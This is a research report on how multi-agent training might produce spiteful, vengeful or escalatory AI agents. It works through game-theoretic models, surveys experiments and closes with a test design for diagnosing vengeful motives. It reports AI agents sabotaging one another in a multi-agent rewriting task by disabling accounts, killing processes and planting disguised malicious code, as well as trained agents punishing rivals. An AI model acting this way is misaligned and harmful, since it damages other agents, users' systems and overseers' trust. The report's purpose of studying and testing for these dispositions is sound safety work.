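# Shaping multi-agent training to avoid vengeful and escalatory AI agents

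## What vengeful dispositions are, and why an agent can profit from them

In multi-agent training, an AI system is trained among other AI systems whose behaviour affects its score. Researchers have long used it to build game-playing programs, and some developers of language models now use it too. It can produce an agent that retaliates. Other agents learn that cheating or attacking this agent goes badly for them, so they leave it alone and its score improves. Retaliation can therefore be useful, but training may leave the agent with something cruder than a sensible policy of self-defence, such as a desire to hurt whoever wronged it or a habit of answering every hostile act with a worse one. This report describes research on when training would produce such agents, and how its designers could avoid them without producing agents that anyone can exploit.

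A disposition is a stable tendency to act a certain way in a given kind of situation, whatever its internal cause. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out that such traits can be largely independent of the goal an agent is given and still affect how it pursues that goal. They think it plausible that evolution favoured vengefulness and aggression in humans and that competitive training could favour the same traits in machines, though the claim about machines is a conjecture.

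### Spite, vengeance and punishment

Suppose a purchasing agent pays 10 for a dataset, and the selling agent delivers junk and keeps the money. The two will never trade again, and nobody else saw the deal or will hear of it. The buyer's only remaining option is to destroy files worth 8 to the seller, at a cost of 3 to itself.

An agent that punishes only for instrumental reasons, meaning to influence later behaviour, keeps its 3 because there is no later behaviour to influence. A vengeful agent gives up its 3 to destroy the files because it values the seller's loss for its own sake. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton) defines spite as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate other agents' preferences, at least under some conditions. Vengefulness is a form of spite in which the condition is a perceived wrong. An agent with generalized spite would have wanted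 to destroy the files even if the seller had delivered what it promised, while for an agent with group-specific spite, the choice would have depended on whose agent the seller was.

A grudge-holding agent keeps punishing after the offender has stopped and made amends. Suppose the seller notices the fault, refunds the 10 and sends the right data. Some vengeful agents would then be satisfied, but a grudge-holder would keep punishing the seller.

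Escalation is about the size of the response. Destroying 8 in answer to a loss of 10 is not escalation, but destroying the seller's entire business would be. An escalatory agent need not be vengeful, and some recent tests of language models show why the distinction matters. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had three copies of one model rewrite the same software, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that the copies quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that killed rival processes in a loop, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's. The outcomes varied widely between models. Across 120 runs per model, 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most of those with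 the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many of the successful runs, the agents apologised and cleaned up after themselves, which an agent holding a grudge would not do.

This is measured escalation, but it is poor evidence of vengefulness, because sabotage helped each agent finish its job. The experiment also did not vary how the models were trained, so we cannot tell from it whether multi-agent training contributed to the escalation.

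The cheated buyer is a clearer case, but a single act of retaliation still shows little about the buyer's motive. The buyer might suspect that someone was watching after all, which would give it an ordinary instrumental reason to retaliate. Or it might follow a fixed rule, "always retaliate", without caring whether the seller suffers. People's motives are hard to infer for similar reasons. Macé and colleagues cite a 2019 review by Jackson and colleagues, which found signs that people do not consciously weigh deterrence when they take revenge, and that they sometimes take it in ways that make no sense as deterrence.

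The motive matters even though the behaviour can look the same. Unlike an instrumental punisher, a vengeful one has no reason to stop when punishing becomes pointless. A spiteful agent also has less reason to settle a conflict, because it counts a fight that destroys resources on both sides partly as a gain. Macé and colleagues add that agents generally work to preserve their preferences, so a spiteful preference is likely to outlast a habit.

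### How agents learn among other agents

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by having it act and scoring the results. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action, and in modern systems a neural network's numerical weights encode that rule. The agent plays through an episode, such as one negotiation, and receives a reward, which is a number the designers have attached to the result. A training algorithm then changes the weights slightly to make actions that tended to precede high rewards more likely. Each change is called a policy update, and a training run includes a very large number of them.

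In multi-agent training, an agent's reward also depends on what other agents do. These other agents, called the co-player population, may be simple scripted programs, older saved versions of the agent, separately trained agents, or copies of the agent itself. Training against copies is called self-play. *SPADE* (2026) traces self-play from TD-Gammon, a backgammon program built by Tesauro and colleagues in the 1990s, to OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, and AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II.

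Self-play with a language model can be simple. *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one model to play both sides of a two-player game, with a different prompt for each role. The two roles take turns. Because the reward arrives only when the conversation ends, the researchers record matches and then update the shared weights from the recordings.

An agent's co-players usually learn too, so if its retaliation lowers their reward for hurting it, they will tend to hurt it less, and the agent benefits. The training update depends only on actions and scores, so it strengthens whatever inner process produced the high-scoring behaviour, whether that was a calculation of consequences or something closer to a liking for revenge. Hammond and colleagues count developers' and users' choices about which models to keep, copy or drop as a selection pressure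 in addition to training.

Public sources only partly show how much of this happens with current language models. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, surveyed 84 papers and systems up to May 2026 and found that the clearest public case was Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train it to coordinate up to 100 sub-agents, and its successor, K2.6, can coordinate up to 300. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code also run agents in parallel, but the companies have not publicly disclosed whether they train for coordination. *Stronger-MAS* uses reinforcement learning to train collaborating models on their own newly generated interactions, and describes this approach as underexplored.

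Some work also uses competitive games, mostly small ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (2026) describes SPIRAL, in which a model improves its reasoning by playing zero-sum games such as poker against itself. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) reports that another method, MARSHAL, uses tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker and a small version of the cooperative card game Hanabi.

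Threats matter mainly in the many settings where players' interests partly agree and partly clash, such as trading, negotiating or sharing a server. A team with a single shared reward has nobody to deter. In a two-player zero-sum game, one side's loss is exactly the other's gain, so a fight can't leave both players worse off (though such games may encourage spite in another way).

### Selten's entry game

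*The chain store paradox* (Selten, 1978) presents the simplest model of this situation. A chain store has a branch in each of 20 towns. Each town has one potential competitor, and the competitors decide in turn whether to open a shop, knowing everything that happened in the earlier towns. If a competitor opens a shop, the chain store can either share the market or start a price war.

| What happens in a town | Incumbent gets | Entrant gets |
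|---|---|---|
| The entrant stays out | 5 | 1 |
| The entrant enters and the incumbent accommodates | 2 | 2 |
| The entrant enters and the incumbent fights | 0 | 0 |

"Entry" here stands for any act that an agent wants to prevent, including the seller's fraud above. Opening a shop is legal, and it is the incumbent's conduct that might concern a competition authority. The incumbent's methods work equally well for protecting a victim or a monopoly.

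In a single town, the game has two Nash equilibria, which are pairs of strategies where neither player could do better by changing only its own. In one, the entrant enters and the incumbent accommodates. In the other, the entrant stays out because the incumbent would fight. Staying out gives the entrant 1 and being fought would give it 0, so the incumbent never has to carry out its threat.

If the entrant enters anyway in the second equilibrium, the incumbent gets 2 by accommodating and 0 by fighting, so it has no reason to fight. Selten had already introduced a stricter standard in 1965, subgame perfection, which rules out this equilibrium and leaves only "enter, accommodate". It requires each player's strategy to remain a best reply from every point in the game onward, including points that play never reaches. What a policy would do at those unreached points is its off-path behaviour. The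 textbook chapter *Subgame Perfection* describes the fault in the rejected equilibrium as reliance on off-path promises that nobody would honour.

By strict reasoning, having 20 towns does not make the incumbent's threat credible, even though one might expect a price war in the first town to frighten entrants in the other 19. In the last town there is nobody left to frighten, so the incumbent accommodates, and the entrant knows it. A fight in the nineteenth town therefore cannot change what happens in the twentieth, so the incumbent accommodates in the nineteenth too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. Everyone enters, and the incumbent collects 20 × 2 = 40.

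An incumbent could instead fight any entry in the first 17 towns and accommodate in the last three. If its reputation keeps all 17 competitors out, it collects 17 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 91. Even if ten of them enter and it fights each one, it still makes 7 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 41, slightly more than the supposedly rational result. The paradox is the conflict Selten described in the abstract of *The Chain Store Paradox*, where he accepted the logic but denied that well-informed players would follow it.

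### When a readiness to fight pays

Deterrence means preventing an act by making the other party expect to lose from it. Execution means carrying out the threat after it has failed to deter. In the entry game, an agent profits only from deterrence and loses only from execution, so a disposition to fight can be profitable even though no single fight is.

Suppose an incumbent meets many entrants, once each, and the order of the towns doesn't matter. Suppose also that entrants can tell what kind of incumbent they face. They all enter against an accommodator, because entering earns them 2 and staying out earns them 1, and the accommodator earns 2 per meeting. Against a fighter, a share q still enters, perhaps because they misread the fighter, don't believe it, or have instructions to enter whatever happens. The fighter earns 5 from each entrant that stays out and 0 from each that enters, so it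 averages 5(1 − q) per meeting, which is more than 2 whenever q is below 0.6. The fighter averages 4.5 if one entrant in ten enters, but if eight in ten enter, it averages 1 and would have done better to accommodate.

Spite could make an agent a fighter. Suppose the incumbent subtracts s times the entrant's payoff from its own. Once entry has happened, accommodating is worth 2 − 2s to the incumbent and fighting is worth 0, so it prefers to fight whenever s is above 1, which makes its threat credible. This is what Macé and colleagues mean by spite as a commitment device. The spiteful incumbent can end up with more money than one that cares only about money.

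The fighter's advantage depends on entrants being able to tell that it will fight. If they cannot, fighters and accommodators face the same rate of entry, e. Both earn 5 from each potential entrant that stays out. When one enters, the accommodator earns 2 and the fighter earns nothing, so the fighter averages 2e less per potential entrant, with no gain to offset the loss.

Bluffing is also a problem, because an agent that looks exactly like a fighter but accommodates when a rival enters can earn more than a real fighter. The bluffer earns 5(1 − q) + 2q, which is 4.4 when q is 0.2, while the real fighter earns 4. If bluffing is easy, bluffers should spread, and entrants should stop believing that apparent fighters will fight.

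Game theorists have taken opposite views of how robust deterrence is under these conditions. In 1982 Kreps and Wilson, and separately Milgrom and Roberts, showed that a little doubt about the incumbent's motives can be enough to sustain it. *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel, 1986) describes the mechanism. Entrants think there is a small probability that the incumbent gains from fighting or can do nothing else, and each price war raises that probability. An ordinary incumbent foresees this and fights in the early towns to pass for the dangerous kind, so nearly all entrants stay away until close to the end. It fights only to deter entry, but this works only because entrants think that a genuine fighter might exist. Trockel thought deterrence could work without even that doubt. If the incumbent settles on its response before it knows whether anyone will enter, the equilibrium in which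 entrants stay out and the incumbent would fight also passes the modern tests of rationality, and reputation can then determine which equilibrium the players end up in.

Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, asked where genuine fighters come from. In their model, a tough incumbent can commit in advance to any plan, and entrants see that plan through a slightly unreliable signal. Commitment then loses all its value, and entrants always enter without being fought. Entrants have already worked out which plan a rational incumbent would choose, so they attribute any surprising signal to error. Committing to fight would therefore hurt the incumbent without deterring anyone.

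For trained agents, this result seems less damaging than it first looks. It excludes commitments to act at random, as Adolph and Wolfstetter acknowledge, and it needs an incumbent that picks its commitment strategically. Agents with different training histories will actually differ, so even a noisy signal gives an entrant some information. The result does matter for a developer who deliberately makes an agent vengeful and expects rivals to take the announcement seriously. Macé and colleagues doubt that rivals will respond much to such a change anyway, because rivals may not know what shaped an agent's preferences or may have already fixed their own commitments. They use this point to argue that making an AI less spiteful would put it at little disadvantage, but it also implies that the spite wasn't giving the AI much protection.

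The pure accommodator is still unattractive because its exploitability, the amount another agent can gain at its expense by choosing a strategy against it, is about as high as the game allows. Macé and colleagues want AI agents to punish uncooperative behaviour sometimes, and they list how to tell proper punishment from spite as an open problem.

So the design problem is to train an agent that is hard to exploit, punishes no more than it needs to, and then stops. The fighter in Selten's game manages only the first. An entrant prefers to stay out if it expects less than 1 from entering, so a price war that leaves it with 0 is harsher than deterrence requires. Training may not correct this excess, because if the threat always works, the fight never happens and a severe response earns the same reward as a measured one. If the threat fails, the fighter keeps giving up profit to fight price wars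 in every town, including the twentieth, where there is nobody left to deter.

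## How multi-agent training can favour spite

Spite makes the incumbent's threat credible in Selten's game, but the game doesn't explain how an agent would come to be spiteful. Macé and colleagues describe four ways that training could produce spite. It could serve as a commitment device, as it does for the incumbent. It could be a direct proxy for reward, where hurting others raises the agent's score even if nobody changes their behaviour in response. A model could learn it by imitating humans who retaliate even when doing so hurts them. Or it could be a generalization failure, where an agent learns something useful in training and then applies it in situations where it only does damage.

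Only the commitment and direct proxy routes depend on training among other agents. Economists worked out the commitment route for evolving populations, and their result is simple enough to check by hand.

### A game that rewards spite

The indirect evolutionary approach models selection on preferences instead of actions. As *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) explains, an individual's preferences shape how it behaves, but its material payoffs determine how common those preferences become. A preference for something other than material payoff can therefore spread if the agents who have it earn higher material payoffs than others.

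DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, use a game from a 1998 paper by Bester and Güth, which they call the externality game. Two agents each choose a number. If one chooses a and the other chooses b, the agent that chose a earns

a(k·b + m − a)

and the other earns b(k·a + m − b). The constant m is positive and only sets the scale. The constant k is the externality, the effect of one agent's choice on the other's payoff. When k is negative, each agent is worse off the more the other does.

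With k = −1 and m = 1, each agent earns its own number times (1 − a − b). This could describe two firms selling the same commodity, where a and b are the quantities they produce and the profit per unit falls as total output rises.

Suppose each agent maximises its own payoff plus α times the other's. An egoist has an α of zero, an altruist has a positive α and a spiteful agent has a negative one. Raising a slightly changes the agent's own payoff at the rate k·b + m − 2a, and changes the other's payoff at the rate k·b. The agent has found its best choice when k·b + m − 2a + α·k·b = 0, which gives

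a = (m + k(1 + α)b) / 2.

The other agent, whose weight is β, follows the matching rule b = (m + k(1 + β)a) / 2. Substituting one rule into the other gives the equilibrium action:

a = m(2 + k(1 + α)) / (4 − k²(1 + α)(1 + β)).

Two egoists in the commodity market each produce 1/3, so the price is 1/3 and each earns 0.111. If one agent is spiteful, with an α of −1/3, it produces 0.4 and the egoist produces 0.3. The price is then 0.3, so the spiteful agent earns 0.12 and the egoist earns 0.09. Two spiteful agents each produce 0.375, which lowers the price to 0.25, so each earns 0.094.

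| | Against an egoist | Against a spiteful agent |
|---|---|---|
| An egoist earns | 0.111 | 0.090 |
| A spiteful agent earns | 0.120 | 0.094 |

The spiteful agent earns more in both columns. Spite therefore spreads through a population of egoists, and as it spreads everyone's earnings fall from 0.111 towards 0.094. An agent that then gave up its spite would earn even less, 0.09. The agents are in a prisoner's dilemma over which preferences to have, rather than which actions to take. Each could have earned 0.125 if they had all held production down to 0.25.

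Spite increases the spiteful agent's earnings because its egoistic rival responds by producing less. If the spiteful agent produced 0.4 instead of 1/3 and the rival kept its output at 1/3, the spiteful agent's earnings would fall from 0.111 to 0.107. But the rival expects the higher output and cuts its own to 0.3, which raises the spiteful agent's earnings to 0.12.

The same reasoning gives the amount of spite that selection settles on. By the rival's rule, each extra unit of a changes b by k(1 + β)/2. An agent that foresaw this would count an extra gain of a·k·k(1 + β)/2 for each unit it added. The spiteful agent doesn't foresee anything, but it counts α·k·b instead, because it cares about the rival's payoff. The two agents choose the same output when α·b = a·k(1 + β)/2. In a population where everyone is alike, a equals b and α equals β, so α = k(1 + α)/2, and therefore

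α = k / (2 − k).

For k = −1 this is −1/3. Possajennikov showed in 2000 that this is the only evolutionarily stable value when agents can differ only in α.

More spite would earn an agent more against egoists but less against other spiteful agents. An agent with an α of −1 produces 0.5, pushes an egoist's output down to 0.25 and earns 0.125. When two such agents meet, each produces 0.5, the price falls to zero and they earn nothing. Even in a population with the milder α of −1/3, an agent with an α of −1 earns only 0.083, compared with 0.094 for the residents.

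The formula also gives altruism when k is positive. If each agent's action helps the other, a known altruist gets more help from its partner, so selection favours altruism. According to later work that DiGiovanni and colleagues cite, the outcome in a wider class of games depends partly on whether more effort by one player makes effort less worthwhile for the other, which is called strategic substitution. Chicken has this property because the more likely one driver is to go straight, the less the other gains by doing so. Spite works as a commitment in such games because the sensible response to aggression is to give way.

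Agents in this model evolve a mild dislike of everyone else's success, whether or not the others have done anything wrong. A related model, in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025), comes closer to vengefulness. Its agents also evolve preferences about each other's payoffs, and some of the types that emerge reward altruists and punish selfish players.

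### What the result assumes

In this model, spite only benefits an agent if other agents know about it. Suppose a spiteful agent in a population of egoists looks like everyone else. Its rival expects an egoist and produces 1/3. The spiteful agent produces about 0.389 and earns 0.108, less than the 0.111 it would have earned as an egoist, while its rival's earnings drop to 0.093. Macé and colleagues cite a 2007 result by Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya that models of this kind don't select for spite or altruism when preferences are hidden.

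DiGiovanni and colleagues keep the assumption that preferences are visible. They point to proofs that players who update their beliefs over repeated games will, under certain conditions, learn to predict each other accurately. But they call visibility a substantive assumption, since players often gain by misrepresenting what they want. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* also relies on this assumption, and describes recognition of the other player's type as the essential ingredient. AI agents that meet thousands of times in training might satisfy the assumption reasonably well, but a stranger that meets one of them after deployment has much less evidence of its preferences.

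The rival must also respond to what it knows. If the egoist sees the spite and keeps producing 1/3 anyway, the spiteful agent gets 0.108 and the egoist gets 0.093, just as when the spite was hidden. The egoist would get only 0.09 by backing down, so an agent that calculates its best reply is easier to exploit here than one that ignores its opponent.

The older models ruled out this kind of stubbornness by assuming that nobody could commit to an action. DiGiovanni and colleagues drop that assumption by adding agents that always play one fixed number, visible to everyone. These agents compete with the rational agents, which work out a best reply given their α. The paper distinguishes evolutionarily stable populations, in which any rare newcomer does worse than the residents and dies out, from neutrally stable ones, in which a newcomer can't do better than the residents but may do equally well,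 so it can drift in.

Their Proposition 1 covers a class of symmetric two-player games that includes this one. It shows that a population can settle in two ways. Either every agent plays the egoists' equilibrium action, here 1/3, regardless of the opponent, or every agent is rational, with an α that was already an equilibrium before fixed actions were possible, such as −1/3. Both populations are neutrally stable in this game, and no population is evolutionarily stable. In the spiteful population, for instance, a newcomer that always produces 0.375 earns 0.094 like everyone else, so selection does not remove it. Spite can therefore persist, but it is no longer the only outcome that selection can produce.

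Spite fares worse in Proposition 2, where DiGiovanni and colleagues subtract a small penalty from the rational agents' payoffs because working out a best reply takes more thought than playing a fixed number. However small the penalty, the only equilibrium left is the population that always plays 1/3, and it is now evolutionarily stable. The spiteful population fails because the newcomer that always produces 0.375 gets the same payoff as the residents before the penalty, which only the residents incur. Spite also achieves nothing against an agent that plays a fixed number, because that agent can't be intimidated.

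That result is for a single game. An agent that relies on fixed actions needs a separate one for each game it plays, while a rational agent can use the same α in all of them. If each additional action takes enough resources, reasoning requires fewer resources overall, and in simulations with mixed games spite and altruism then evolved again. The case for spite as a commitment therefore depends on agents facing enough variety that a general attitude takes fewer resources than a list of specific responses. Training for general-purpose AI agents seems likely to be varied, but how the resource requirements would compare inside a neural network is unknown.

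### The secret handshake

Another objection is that newcomers who cooperate with one another could displace the spiteful agents, who each earn 0.094 when 0.125 is available. Suppose a few newcomers produce 0.375 when they meet residents, so that they earn 0.094 like everyone else, but produce 0.25 when they recognise one another, and earn 0.125. They never do worse than the residents and sometimes do better, so they should spread. Robson described this strategy in 1990, and it became known as the secret handshake. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya later used it to show that, if agents can have any preferences and can see one another's, only efficient outcomes are stable. Their newcomer is indifferent between all outcomes, so every action is a best reply, and it can copy the residents when it meets them and cooperate with other newcomers. The argument rules out both the population of spiteful agents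 and the population that produces 1/3 as stable outcomes.

DiGiovanni and colleagues reply that an agent using the handshake should have a higher complexity cost than either a fixed-action agent or an ordinary rational one, because it has to recognise its own kind and switch between two ways of playing. They prove that, with this cost included, the population playing 1/3 withstands the handshake in a single game, because the newcomer can earn at most 0.111 minus its extra cost. For agents that play many games, they only conjecture that a large enough cost would have a similar effect. Spite can survive only in that case, so their proof does not show that a spiteful population would withstand the handshake.

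Their reply also depends on the newcomers being rare. Newcomers lose something every time they attempt the handshake, and they seldom benefit from it if they almost never meet their own kind. Copies of a single AI model may meet each other often, and would then have more to gain from a handshake than the rare newcomers in the evolutionary argument.

### From evolution to reinforcement learning

This is a model of evolution, and applying it to machine learning is an inference, which DiGiovanni and colleagues make cautiously. Training updates policies according to reward, much as selection changes a population according to fitness. Some researchers also argue that neural networks are biased towards simple functions, and this bias might play the role of the model's complexity costs. DiGiovanni and colleagues conclude that agents trained together may develop spite or altruism to the extent that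 the training tasks satisfy the model's assumptions.

However, selection by copying doesn't always favour the behaviour that earns the highest average reward. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) give an example in which all copies of an agent face the same choice between two actions. One action is right in 80% of generations and the other in 20%, and copies that choose wrongly leave no descendants. A copy that always takes the first action succeeds 80% of the time, but a lineage of such copies dies out the first time the other action is right. The fastest-growing lineage splits its copies 80 to 20 between the actions, although each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time. A training algorithm that maximised average reward would choose always taking the first action, the policy that dies out. Brennan, Lo and Zhao apply their theory to AI agents and tested it on small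 neural networks, but they say their experiments don't establish that the same mechanisms govern deployed language models.

Timing is a further difficulty. In the externality game, a spiteful preference gets full credit for the rival's retreat, but a reinforcement learning update usually credits an action only with rewards from the same episode. If the rival retreats within that episode, the update can reinforce the aggression that caused the retreat. If the rival learns to retreat only after many later updates, the agent still benefits, but the algorithm doesn't credit the earlier aggression. Tournaments that keep or discard whole agents over long periods are closer to the evolutionary model in this respect.

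*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) reports an experiment that is quite directly relevant, although it wasn't designed to test spite. Small language models were trained to trade an asset. Two traders privately learn what the asset is worth, and each one's expected profit is its order times the difference between that value and the price, which moves with their combined orders. The effect of orders on the price was held fixed for the language models, which makes their game a repeated version of the externality game with k = −1, in different units. In both games, agents that maximise their joint earnings get 9/8 of what egoists get.

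Tran and Yu scored trading on an index where 0 is the egoists' equilibrium and 1 is the level that maximises joint profit. Stable spite would mean orders an eighth larger than the egoists', for a score of −0.5. After self-play, a model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.15 in a thin market and 0.12 in a deep one, while a model with 0.6 billion scored 0.05 and 1.18. The smaller model's 1.18 came from a habit of ordering exactly the asset's value, which happened to look like collusion. When the researchers forced one trader to deviate, its partner didn't respond.

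This looks much more like the fixed-action population of Proposition 2 than like spite. The evidence is limited because the models were tiny by current standards and played only one kind of game, in which the theory already predicts an advantage for fixed rules.

Tran and Yu also trained models to set prices in competition with another firm, and the training opponent made a large difference. In self-play, the 0.6-billion-parameter model learned to add a fixed markup to its costs and ignore its rival's price cuts. When it trained against a scripted rival that copied its last price, it learned to keep prices high but never to punish. When the scripted rival kept undercutting it, it learned to match the cuts. Agents trained against the undercutting rival were then paired with copies of themselves, and in four of nine training runs they punished a price cut enough to make it unprofitable. They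 did so only when training credited each action with later profits as well as immediate ones. With immediate profits alone, the model in the reported run went back to ignoring its rival, which fits the point about timing.

None of the models learned to wage a price war against the cheating rival, even though one would have deterred the rival and recovered its cost. The untrained model hardly ever tried one, so training had almost nothing to reinforce. When the researchers forced price wars during training, the model learned to wage them, but in three of four runs it did so only in situations like those where they had been forced. So an agent can fail to learn a profitable vengeful strategy because it never happens to try it. That is less reassuring for larger models, which have been trained on a great deal of text about revenge and may try it sooner. The experiment measured only behaviour,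 and Tran and Yu count any sufficient response as enforcement, whatever rule produced it, so a model that matches price cuts may not be aiming to harm its rival.

### When hurting others raises the score

The direct-proxy route avoids most of these complications because other agents don't have to notice the spite or react to it. The agent with hidden spite earned 0.108, while its egoist rival earned 0.093. Spite lowered that agent's earnings by 0.003, which counts against it if training scores each agent on its own earnings. But if training keeps whichever agent earned more, it keeps the spiteful one. Macé and colleagues make the same point about selecting for the highest score in a group, where anything that lowers the other agents' scores improves an agent's chance of coming top.

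Relative-performance selection means rewarding or keeping agents for scoring better than others rather than for the score itself. When there are two agents, an agent that maximises its earnings minus the other's has an α of −1, and in the commodity market two such agents produce until the price is zero. Macé and colleagues add that spite needn't be a training error in this setting, because an agent that faithfully learned its training objective would want others to do badly.

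Zero-sum games put similar pressure on an agent even without a tournament. *SPIRAL* (2025) reports that the reasoning skills language models develop through self-play on such games transfer broadly to other tasks. This doesn't show whether an interest in the opponent's defeat would transfer too. "Win the game" and "make the other player lose" earn identical rewards in a zero-sum game, so the rewards can't determine which goal the model learns. Only the second goal is spiteful, and the two would lead to different behaviour only in situations where both sides could gain.

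In their section on selection pressures, Hammond and colleagues suggest that competitive training could favour vengefulness, aggression, risk-seeking, selfishness, dishonesty, deception and spite towards out-groups. This might happen if developers select AI systems on relative performance, or if the systems' objectives directly conflict, as when several agents must gain control of the same limited resource. Selection could work much faster on software than on animals, because training can change an agent's parameters directly, developers can rewrite and recombine its components, and agents can alter their own behaviour through their prompts.

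Hammond and colleagues accept that cooperation often depends on a willingness to punish defectors, but they call vengefulness a crude tool for this and would prefer carefully calibrated penalties. They also ask whether agents rewarded for relative performance are more prone to conflict than agents rewarded for absolute performance, and whether any such effect persists after further training. In 2025 they described such questions as largely unanswered.

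In a case study by Vallinder and Hughes, the same selection rule led to quite different levels of cooperation depending on the model. Populations of language-model agents played a repeated game in which they could donate resources to one another. The better-performing half of each generation survived, and new agents received advice from the survivors. Claude agents cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time across generations, GPT-4 agents started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini agents were often below 60%. The experiment didn't measure spite, and its design can't rule out that the changes came from how each model rewrote its strategies instead of from selection.

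Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) included a control for that problem in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They paid 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a different system prompt, to answer arithmetic questions. Copies that went bankrupt were replaced by new ones with altered versions of the prompts that had earned the most. In one market, wrong answers cost nothing, but every token, the unit of text a model writes, cost money. Over 25 rounds, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, because prompts that led to less writing also led to less working out. In a control group with no selection, accuracy didn't fall. Nobody told the agents about the costs or the competition, so selection changed a trait that the market had put no price on, without any scheming by the agents. Selection could spread spite in the same way if spite tended to accompany playing to win inside a model. That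 link is speculative, and Pilgrim and colleagues describe most arguments about harmful AI evolution as abstract.

Training against rivals has produced other bad behaviour. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had two 8-billion-parameter models write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts, and trained each on the versions that simulated audiences preferred. Harmful content became more common in nine of ten comparisons. The largest increase was in the share of one model's social media posts that contained disinformation, which rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. But the models could succeed only by pleasing the audience and had no way to damage a competitor, so the experiment couldn't have revealed spite even if the training had encouraged it.

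Competition doesn't always reward harm, either. In a ten-agent tournament in *MemeEconomy* (2026), language models chose content for online forums and competed for karma, the forums' approval points. The three agents that chose the least harmful content took the top three places, and the two that chose the most finished last. Nine of the ten would have earned more karma without their harmful choices. The forums sometimes removed harmful posts, which hurt the agents that had chosen them. Spite has an advantage only if agents can hurt each other and the scoring makes it worthwhile.

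### Imitated and misapplied revenge

The remaining routes don't require competition. A model trained to imitate people will see many cases of retaliation that didn't benefit the retaliator, and valuing revenge is one way to predict them. Some evidence suggests that language models have learned this. *Outraged AI* (2025) let models and humans pay to wipe out the earnings of someone who had divided money unfairly, and found that the models put emotion ahead of cost. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found something different in a game where players contribute to a common pot and can then pay to punish one another. The agents' punishment wasn't revenge, because how much an agent received in one round had almost no correlation with how much it dealt out in the next. It was also badly aimed, since the agents tended to punish the larger contributors. Both experiments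 used prompts to place models in the games, so they don't show what multi-agent training adds to the models' existing tendencies.

A generalization failure could turn useful retaliation into spite. Macé and colleagues think pressure towards simplicity could favour a plain desire to see cheaters suffer, because that desire may be easier for a network to represent or find than a calculation of when punishment deters.

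Training might also favour spite over vengefulness because spite is simpler. A generally spiteful agent needs to know only what others want, while a vengeful one must also recognise what counts as a wrong in each new situation. DiGiovanni and colleagues make a similar point about "moralistic" strategies, which punish wrongdoers and anyone who fails to punish them. These strategies need a detailed understanding of each game, and a simpler strategy could displace them if the behaviour they enforce is only slightly better than being punished. However, a language model may already have a broad concept of wrongdoing from its training on human text, in which case it would have little left to learn.

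Selection pressures are also a poor guide to how far a misapplied desire for revenge would go. Deterrence plausibly explains why people want wrongdoers to suffer, but as Macé and colleagues point out, nobody could have predicted from it that several belief systems would condemn sinners to eternal torment. They conclude that developers can't rely on theory alone and should search for situations that bring out spite in a trained model.

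## How to test whether an agent is vengeful

A developer who searches a trained model for spite will probably find some act of retaliation. That act could come from self-interest, vengefulness or a fixed rule, as could the cheated buyer's destruction of the seller's files. To find out which motive produced the buyer's response, the developer can put the buyer through a series of nearly identical situations, changing one fact at a time.

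Let c be the cost of destroying the files, h the harm to the seller, and F whatever the buyer expects to gain later from having done it. An instrumental punisher destroys the files when F is greater than c. A vengeful agent also puts a value v on each unit of harm to the wrongdoer, so it destroys them when

F + v·h > c.

Here v acts like a negative α in the externality game, except that it applies only after a perceived wrong. In the original example, c is 3, h is 8 and F is zero, so the buyer destroys the files only if v is above 3/8. The table assumes a vengeful buyer with a v of 0.5.

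| The buyer's situation | Instrumental punisher | Vengeful agent | Agent with a fixed habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| More deals to come, and the seller will know why it lost the files | Destroys them if this protects enough future business | Destroys them | Destroys them |
| More deals to come, but the seller will blame a faulty disk | Leaves them | Destroys them | Destroys them |
| Last deal, and nobody else will hear of it | Leaves them | Destroys them | Destroys them |
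| Last deal, and destroying the files costs 5 | Leaves them | Leaves them | Destroys them |
| Last deal, and the seller has a backup, so it loses nothing | Leaves them | Leaves them | Destroys them |
| Last deal, and the seller has apologised and refunded the money | Leaves them | Leaves them, unless it holds grudges | Depends on the rule |

Without the backup, a habit and a desire for revenge would look much the same. Destroying files that the seller can restore costs the buyer 3 and hurts no one else, so only a habit would explain it. The tester should also include an honest seller, to check for generalized spite. Some agents might punish only because they dislike being worse off than others. Making the buyer rich enough at the start to stay ahead even after being cheated removes that reason.

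### Taking away the future

Announcing the last round is the simplest way to make F zero, but the agent may not use the information. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Qwen 2.5 models contributed to a common pot over ten rounds. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, contributed more when the game had no fixed end than when it had one. But when the prompt announced the final round, that model contributed its usual amount at all but one randomness setting. If such a model punished in the final round, it would probably be because it hadn't taken the ending into account. A tester should therefore check that the agent changes some other behavior in the final round, such as how much it gives to build goodwill.

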